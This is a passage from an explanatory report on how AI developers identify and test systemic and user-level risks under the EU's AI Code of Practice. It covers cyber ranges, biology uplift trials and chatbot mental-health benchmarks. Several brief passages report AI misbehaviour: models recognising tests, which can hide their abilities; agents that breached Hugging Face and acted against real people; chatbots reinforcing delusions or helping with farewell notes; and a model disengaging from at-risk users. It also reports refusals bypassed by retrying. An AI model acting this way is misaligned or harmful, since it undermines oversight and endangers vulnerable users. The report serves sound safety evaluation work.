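The remaining requirement is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and public mental health may not meet it. A developer could point out that older and smaller models also agree with people in despair. If a weak model can do the same damage, the developer might conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The developer would then remove the risk from the list and would not have to write scenarios or define acceptable risk levels for it under the Code.

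Newer models' abilities may still make some of the harm possible, since these models can remember earlier conversations and keep up a persuasive exchange for hours. An evaluator could check by running the same simulated conversations on an older model and a newer one, but the result could mislead because it leaves out how many people use each model. For example, the older model might give dangerous advice to two in every 10,000 users in crisis and have 100,000 such users, so 20 people would receive it. The newer model might give it to only one in 10,000 but have a million such users, so 100 people would receive it. The test would suggest that the risk does not come from the newer model's greater abilities, because that model is safer for each user, even though it gives dangerous advice to five times as many people.

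CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that developers should consider the reach of the most advanced models, because the AI Act treats systemic risk as increasing with both capability and reach. It also disputes the claim that rights violations are unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even though they understood the dialect better. A similar comparison of how smaller and larger models respond to people in crisis would be better evidence of what advanced models add than either side's intuition.

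The Code's drafters preferred a narrower reading. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the Code for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the drafters expected hundreds of models to pass that threshold within a few years. They were understandably concerned about burdening companies whose models are no longer advanced. The Commission could address this by raising the threshold so that the rules cover fewer companies, as the drafters also suggested, without dropping any risk from the lists of those still covered.

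Harm to public mental health might still be listed as a form of harmful manipulation, which is always included. The Code's description of manipulation mentions conversations with many turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. But it also requires "strategic distortion" aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and a chatbot that agrees with one despairing person at a time does not fit that requirement well.

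If a user then died, the developer might well have to report a serious incident involving a risk missing from its own list. The report would count as evidence when the developer next compiled its list. But public mental health was already on the long list, and more deaths would not by themselves show that the risk is specific to advanced models.

If the developer keeps the risk, it can build a scenario from the STPA example. A student who has dropped out of university talks to the chatbot every night for six weeks. The chatbot remembers each conversation and increasingly agrees that the student's friends are better off without the student. The monitor scores each message separately and never interrupts. The student stops answering the phone and attempts suicide. An evaluator can test how the chatbot and the monitor behave in this scenario, but needs clinical evidence to judge how much the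 conversations contributed to the attempt.

An evaluator who drops the risk should at least write down why, and what evidence would justify restoring it to the list. Evaluators who don't work under the Code don't need to apply this filter.

### The dispute over the four specified risks

For the four specified risks, the drafters made the decision on every developer's behalf. The list changed several times between November 2024 and July 2025:

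| Version | Risks that every developer must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Developers may add more |
| Second draft | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human oversight, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers commit to considering a further list |
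| Third draft | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | An optional list, which now includes discrimination |
| Final text | The same four | Developers compile a list from the five types of risk, then filter it |

Researchers at Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the first version gave too much attention to remote hazards and too little to more likely ones. They called loss of control a "speculative notion" without a clear definition, cited research suggesting that CBRN risks were still remote, and said that automated AI research was not a risk in itself. They considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded.

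The researchers expected systemic harm to come mainly from companies using immature AI at enormous scale, without anyone intending harm, and they thought the draft almost entirely missed this. For example, AI-written code could cause a worldwide computer outage, or a model could misread people's files when deciding who receives unemployment benefits. The researchers feared that work on the listed risks would use up the effort needed for such problems. They also suspected that the drafters had chosen the listed risks partly because large developers already had policies on them and would easily accept them.

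Hugging Face has an interest in this, since many of the models it hosts come from small developers who would struggle to pay for elaborate assessments. But the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives some support to the company's point about choosing risks for convenience. Besides severity and speed, the draft's criteria for selecting risks included whether international reports already recognised the risk and whether developers or scientists had shown that they could assess parts of it. These criteria are practical, but they favour the risks that well-funded laboratories have already chosen to study.

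The drafters justified including uncertain risks mainly as a precaution. In the first draft, they wanted stricter measures for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm", so that a developer would have to reduce such a risk or show convincingly that it was extremely unlikely. The final Code refers to the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data are too scarce or poor for a complete assessment. Under the Code, developers should also consider where AI research and adoption are heading when they identify risks.

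This is a strong argument for keeping biological weapons on the list, because evidence from an attack would come too late for its victims. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a response to the third draft, called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. OpenAI's agents later breached Hugging Face, which makes it difficult to keep calling the hazard implausible, though it doesn't prove that people had lost the ability to shut the agents down.

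The drafters said, in a passage CDT quotes, that discrimination came off the list because risks of this kind are "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act and by other EU laws. Nobody was arguing that discrimination was too uncertain to assess, so precaution does not explain its removal. CDT replied that most of those other rules apply only to finished AI systems or to particular kinds of company. The assessment duties in the Digital Services Act, for example, cover only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may therefore have to deal with a bias it cannot see or remove.

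The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. The examples that developers must draw on when they compile the long list now include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, as well as public mental health, which the first two drafts did not name. But a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer can consider all of these and then drop them. One argument against dropping them is that the precautionary principle refers to adoption, and a forecast of adoption would reveal harms that grow with the number of users.

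### What developers' own frameworks list

Large developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and those covered even fewer risks. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reported that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four specified risks. Meta's left out loss of control, and Anthropic's had nothing on managing manipulation. Developers had already left other harms out of their frameworks, which is evidence that the Code did not cause the omission. This also supports Hugging Face's suspicion about where the Code's list came from.

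The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks that five companies had in November 2025 with the Code's procedure:

| Company | Main risks in the framework | How the company chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, automated AI research; cyber operations under review | Commissioned research, experts, forecasters and other companies |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Internal research and outside advice, with five criteria for full tracking |
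| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research; misalignment on an exploratory basis | "Early research", with no formal process described |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to their causes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | No formal process described |

The Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Some of the five frameworks in the table predate the final Code, and companies have since revised their policies. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers all four specified risks.

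Meta's method is the closest to an engineering analysis. Its staff define a catastrophic outcome, map how it could happen, and look for scenarios where a model could be decisive. The risk must be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. The "net new" condition resembles the Code's requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities, and it could exclude harm to mental health for the same reason. xAI worked with outside experts to identify five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and restricts its models' help with them, but did not combine those steps into full scenarios.

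The companies give less detail on how they would find a risk that is not yet on their lists. Meta holds workshops with outside experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic use red-teaming and pay people who report flaws. These methods can reveal unexpected risks, but a person paid to find ways around a safeguard has little reason to look for harms that the safeguard was not meant to prevent. Google DeepMind has committed to keep checking whether other areas could pose severe risks.

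Anthropic said in its 2025 framework that it had left out highly persuasive models because, after consulting experts, it judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". Under the Code's precautionary principle, poor understanding of a risk is a reason to examine it more closely. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it now has to assess harmful manipulation anyway, but a developer could still use the same reasoning to leave out a risk that is not one of the Code's four.

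## Testing whether a model could help cause mass harm

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they test parts of a risk scenario under safer conditions. For the earlier scenario of an attack through a hospital supplier's software, an evaluator could ask the model questions about software flaws, or give it a flawed program and see whether it finds the flaw. Security specialists could spend a week trying to get dangerous help from it. The evaluator could also have the model attack an imitation of the supplier's network, or recruit people with modest skills and compare how far they get with and without the model.

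These tests are ordered by how closely they resemble a real attack. The closer ones generally take longer and cost more, so evaluators run many question sets and very few trials with people.

### Question sets

A question set is a fixed list of questions, usually from specialists. The evaluator gives the questions to the model and counts the correct answers. Biology has several question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that the best models already beat human experts on tests of laboratory planning, troubleshooting and biological knowledge.

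A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a criminal might still be unable to use it. A beginner may not know the technical terms in the questions or notice when an answer is wrong. Written answers also can't show whether someone has the manual skill to follow them. A low score is often more informative, because a model that fails easy questions on a subject is unlikely to be much help with it, unless it was refusing to answer. Developers can therefore use question sets to decide which models need slower tests.

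### Task-based tests

In a task-based test, the evaluator gives the model a job and the tools to do it, then checks the result. In cybersecurity the job is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 96 cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes their four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for experts with at least ten years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

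AISI also converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The tasks then became too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt.

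Difficulty for people is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how well two OpenAI models found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so an evaluator can't assume that a model that struggles at one level will fail at the next.

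Testing a model on separate tasks leaves out much of what makes an attack difficult, because the evaluator has already chosen the target and divided up the work. A real attacker also has to decide what to try next and recover when something goes wrong.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers with relevant training, such as virologists or security testers, try to get dangerous help from the model using any method they like. The evaluator records what help they got, how long it took and how useful they think it would be. A specialist who gets a vague answer can rephrase the question or follow up on a promising detail, which isn't possible with a fixed test.

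Red-teamers also attack a model's safeguards. Under the Code, developers must test safeguards against deliberate attempts to get round them, and do so more thoroughly the more their case for releasing the model depends on those safeguards. Some safeguards are weak. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. DeepSeek V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it, and users can often retrain such models to stop refusing.

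The results depend heavily on who is on the team and how long they have. A team that finds nothing in three days might have found something in three weeks, and other evaluators can't easily repeat the work to check. An expert's success is also weak evidence of what a beginner could do, because the expert can recognise and discard the model's mistakes.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. The evaluator gives the model a starting point, an objective and a computing budget, then records how far it gets. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

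Folkerts and colleagues published results from this range in 2026. Anterola and colleagues consider the range the best public proxy for a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human help, though not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower. Open-weight models were some months behind. In July, AISI reported that the best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

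AISI has since built harder ranges. It spent five months on one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
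|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the research section without being told how. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the typical cost was $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

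The range was easier to attack than a well-defended company network in several ways. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. The results are therefore good evidence of what these models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately.

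Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both judgements are reasonable because defences vary widely. A hospital supplier with old software and nobody on duty at night could be an easier target than Zero Energy.

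Switching off the safeguards makes the test less like an attack through ChatGPT, where OpenAI can block requests and ban users, but more relevant to open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards themselves. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

### Trials with people

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The evaluator randomly divides participants into two groups, gives only one group the model, and compares their results. This test resembles misuse by people more closely than the other four do, because its results depend on participants' misunderstandings and clumsy questions as well as the model's answers.

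Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

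Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

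Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a person with an AI model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit for beginners in mid-2025, but it does not show that there was no benefit.

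Novices gained much more in a study done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures of 1.4 and 4.16 aren't directly comparable. But we would expect a large gain on computers and a small one in the lab if manual skill was the main obstacle.

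Models have changed a great deal since the laboratory trial ended in August 2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and by December 2026 AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Mistakes in analysing genetic data were common in the trial, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer of them. They caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Current models might help more, but the trial can't show how much. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still considered the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical safety threshold.

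### Scores that are too low or too high

A test understates a model's ability if the evaluator fails to bring it out fully. Elicitation means bringing out that ability through better prompts, more tools, a larger computing budget or further training. AISI normally limits each of its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so that it can compare models over time, but this limit lowers the best models' scores. GPT-5.5 fell short of a perfect score on one of the six longest tasks, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, and thinks the newest models would do better still with more.

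People can also fail to get all the help a model could give. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although they could have photographed their work and asked what had gone wrong. Such clumsy use is realistic for an untrained person acting alone, but the trial probably underestimates how much help a group would get after practising for a year.

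Safety precautions can also lower scores. AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet, but a real attacker would be able to go online. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had tightened its controls after agents in an earlier test acted against real people. Bengio and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests. This can also hide dangerous abilities.

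Tests that leave out practical barriers overstate the real danger. When planning the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of those without would complete the core tasks. Forecasters and subject experts expected 27% and 12%, respectively. The actual figures were about 5% with models and 7% without, so even people who knew the field had underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners. An evaluator who relies on a question set, which involves no laboratory work, could overestimate the danger by much more.

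The trial left out some barriers, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. They also couldn't ask another person for help or study between sessions, as a real group might. It is hard to say whether these differences make the trial's estimate too high or too low.

AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum for what the models can do, because better tools or a human guiding the attack could improve them. But the test had no security team, so the success rate may be far above what the same models would achieve against a well-defended company. These errors run in opposite directions but don't necessarily cancel out, so an evaluator should separately report the least the model has shown it can do and the barriers the test left out. With a single adjusted score, readers couldn't tell which of the two had changed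 when a new model did better.

Developers often have to decide before the evidence is clear, and some add safeguards when tests can't rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI similarly said, before it placed Astra at its highest cyber level, that early results were too strong to rule that level out. The laboratory trial's results came after the 2025 precautions and still allow for a substantial benefit from using a model, so they don't show that those precautions were excessive.

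### The Code's rules for tests

The quality rules in Appendix 3 of the Code cover both overestimates and underestimates of risk. They require the tests in a developer's full risk assessment before a release to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers can use lighter tests for routine checks during training.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible for the conditions of the test. Evaluators can support it with large samples, repeated runs, and checks that the test questions were not in the model's training data. Hong and colleagues strengthened the laboratory trial by registering their main measure in advance and concealing from assessors which participants had used a model, but the trial had too few successes to give a precise answer. The setup error in Zero Energy also weakened internal validity, because the models took a slightly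 different test from the one AISI had designed.

Evaluators can help demonstrate external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world, as AISI did for Zero Energy. This is useful to readers, but it doesn't make the test more realistic, and the Code sets no limit on how large the differences may be. For the hospital scenario, a developer could add simulated security staff to the range or ask hospital suppliers how quickly they usually notice an intrusion.

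Reproducibility means that other evaluators get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This can conflict with the need to keep test material secret. If a developer publishes its test questions, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, and detailed questions about weapons could be dangerous in themselves. The Code therefore lets developers share such material securely with the EU AI Office, so that at least one outside body can check the work.

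Samwald and colleagues also require evaluators to get at least as much capability out of a model as the misusers in the relevant scenario could. For a lone beginner, that might mean ordinary prompts and a few hours of practice. For an experienced criminal group, it could mean specialised software, a large computing budget and further training to remove the model's refusals. Evaluators therefore need to describe the attacker in the scenario before choosing a test. Matching the attacker is a minimum, because the Code separately requires the most advanced elicitation methods available. Evaluators must also test the model with the same tools it will have in the products built on it.

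The Code's usual minimum of 20 business days is enough for many runs on a cyber range, since a computer can do several at once, but it is far too short for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks in the laboratory and was published six months later. A company that wants to release a model within a couple of months will usually have to rely on trials of older models and on faster tests that show how much the new one has improved. This comparison works only if the faster tests aren't too easy for both models.

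Test teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. The Code suggests, for example, a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Outside evaluators must also be qualified, and a company that can't find qualified ones must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management. This is difficult to judge when developers pay for the tests. A small testing company that gets half its income from one developer might hesitate to publish bad results, even if its contract allows it to. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Some suggested how to score financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified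 independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office published its response in October, but says its views may still change.

### A proposal to test ability and behaviour together

Before any of these rules apply, regulators have to decide which models have systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published an outside expert's proposal for how to decide, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), which does not represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren recommends combining two triggers, a high score on tests of general ability and a poor score on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to cause harm. The AILuminate benchmark, for example, sends models dangerous requests, and many models fail on more than 10% of them.

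Vanschoren mainly argues that high ability and high risk are different things. A model with average scores on general reasoning tests might still readily help with a cyberattack, and those tests would not reveal this. Safety benchmarks measure such behaviour directly, though Vanschoren acknowledges that many are immature and cover only some of the risks. Vanschoren also recommends red-teaming for dangers that fixed tests miss, and suggests that expert groups update the benchmarks every six months.

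Vanschoren proposes testing in two stages to limit costs. Evaluators would first give every general-purpose model inexpensive tests of general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. They would run detailed tests for biological, cyber and other specific risks only if the model exceeded an ability threshold, did badly on the quick checks or was intended for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis.

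Testing in two stages partly defeats the purpose of having two triggers. A model of average ability that readily helped with cyberattacks could skip the detailed cyber tests, because the first stage's quick checks don't cover cyberattacks. Regulators could fix this by adding a small sample of requests about weapons and hacking to the first stage.

Safety benchmarks are also less informative about open-weight models. A low failure rate may show only that the developer trained the model to refuse. Regulators should give more weight to what these models can do after someone removes their safeguards.

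## Testing for harm to individual users

A chatbot can harm its user in an ordinary conversation, without an attacker or any special skill. Evaluators therefore test how the model tends to behave more than what it can do. They mainly check whether it encourages suicide or self-harm, supports delusions, leads users to depend on it emotionally, gives dangerous health advice or harms minors.

Until recently, most safety evaluations judged a model's outputs in isolation, and few examined how people interact with it. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) found this in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a review of more than 200 evaluations from 2018 to the end of 2023.

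### Single-prompt benchmarks

In the simplest kind of test, the evaluator sends the chatbot one message and grades the reply. The AILuminate benchmark works this way for each of its 12 hazard categories. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the procedure for version 1.0:

1. Contractors write prompts for each hazard. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* explains that 12,000 prompts are public, for practice, and another 12,000 are private, for the official test.
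2. Software sends each prompt to the chatbot and records its reply.
3. Several AI models act as a jury and decide whether the reply violates the benchmark's written rules. MLCommons trained some of them on replies that three people had labelled. It keeps the make-up of the jury secret, because a developer could otherwise use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score.
4. Software calculates the percentage of violating replies, overall and for each hazard, and converts it into a grade.

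Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The others depend on a reference score. MLCommons sets it by taking the two best-scoring open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using the worse of their scores. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference systems gave violating replies to 2% of prompts, a figure invented for illustration.

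| Grade | Share of replies that violate the rules | With a 2% reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference score | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

In this example, a chatbot could give a bad reply to one dangerous prompt in 100 and still be "Very Good". Its grade could also fall without any change in its behaviour if the small systems used as the reference improved. MLCommons designed the jury to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly marks many safe replies as violations. This adds some uncertainty, and a chatbot's margin of error can cover more than one grade.

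Several of the most advanced models earned ratings of "Very Good" or "Good" under normal conditions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). All the models tested did worse on prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

Single-prompt tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and evaluators can use them to quickly identify a chatbot that answers openly dangerous requests. But people in crisis often don't make such requests. AILuminate also leaves out inaccurate medical advice, such as a wrong dose that could harm a user, although it tests whether chatbots give health advice they aren't qualified to give.

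### Simulated conversations

Evaluators can study longer conversations by having a second AI model play the user. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test. They wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message, facts for the teenager to reveal later and a description of a safe response. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply.

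At certain points, the evaluators copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. If the chatbot suggested talking to a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the evaluators could compare how the chatbot handled the two responses. They ran 32,555 conversations in total. In about half of them, the chatbot received instructions that gave the user's age range and told it to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence.

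| What the chatbot got wrong | Failures without the instructions | Failures with them |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

Mock and colleagues counted a failure if the chatbot failed in any version of a scenario, so these figures are higher than the failure rates per conversation would be. But they did not count partly adequate replies as failures. With the instructions, 67% of results on emotional dependence were partly adequate, which left only about 18% fully adequate.

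The instructions worked best on behaviour that they explicitly discouraged. They made no difference to how often chatbots missed a hint of suicidal thoughts, probably because a chatbot has to recognise the hint before it can follow an instruction about it. But recognition alone wasn't enough. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots wrote before replying. The replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but didn't plan all the necessary steps, and 14% when it included a full plan.

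When the simulated teenager kept pushing after a refusal, the failure rate for chatbots without the extra instructions rose by 11.8 percentage points for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 points for advice on medication. Even with those instructions, chatbots failed the criterion on medical diagnosis in 66% of cases. These criteria concern whether a chatbot oversteps its role, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the diagnosis was wrong or that a real teenager would have come to harm.

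Other evaluators make the simulated user try to provoke a failure. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, combined five user vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to approve a risky plan. They ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users with symptoms of psychosis or mania. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Because the simulated users were looking for weaknesses, these results show where chatbots are likely to fail but not how often they fail in everyday use.

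The non-profit Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised patterns from real chats. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce the patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce then simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A reply might recommend professional help and also supply the note, so a grader who only checked for a helpline number would count it as safe.

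The company mpathic had found a similar pattern in the spring when it tested six models with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, as reported in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or developed slowly.

A chatbot can also fail by being too cautious. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of risk. Clinicians recommend the opposite, because a person who has just confided in someone may feel abandoned if the conversation ends. A test that counts only harmful statements would miss this.

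### Clinicians and AI models as graders

Clinicians would need years to grade tens of thousands of conversations, so evaluators usually have an AI model grade them and compare its grades with clinicians' grades on a small sample. In the *SAFE-Teen* study, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations. The AI grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the decisions were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all, and only 58 were about the quality of a reply. On those 58, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Evaluators use such scales because simple percentages can mislead when failures are rare. If 95 of 100 replies are safe, a grader that calls every reply safe will agree with a perfect clinician 95% of the time while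 missing every dangerous one.

Clinicians also disagree with one another. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.49 between the AI grader and a clinician, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The AI grader was therefore about as consistent with clinicians as they were with each other, but neither correlation is high. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

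When graders disagree this much, small differences between chatbots' scores mean little, and evaluators should publish how often their graders disagreed. They should also check whether an AI grader favours models from its own developer. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Anthropic's models both to play the user and to grade the replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest. When they retested it with an OpenAI model in both roles, it scored somewhat worse, but still better than any other chatbot had in the original test.

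### How much a test without failures can prove

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 simulated conversations and the chatbot handles all of them safely. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up.

Statisticians can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, it gets through one conversation safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent conversations with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a test without failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

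(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

For 1,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If a million at-risk users each had one such conversation a week, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a week. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. To lower the bound to ten failures a week, the evaluator would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

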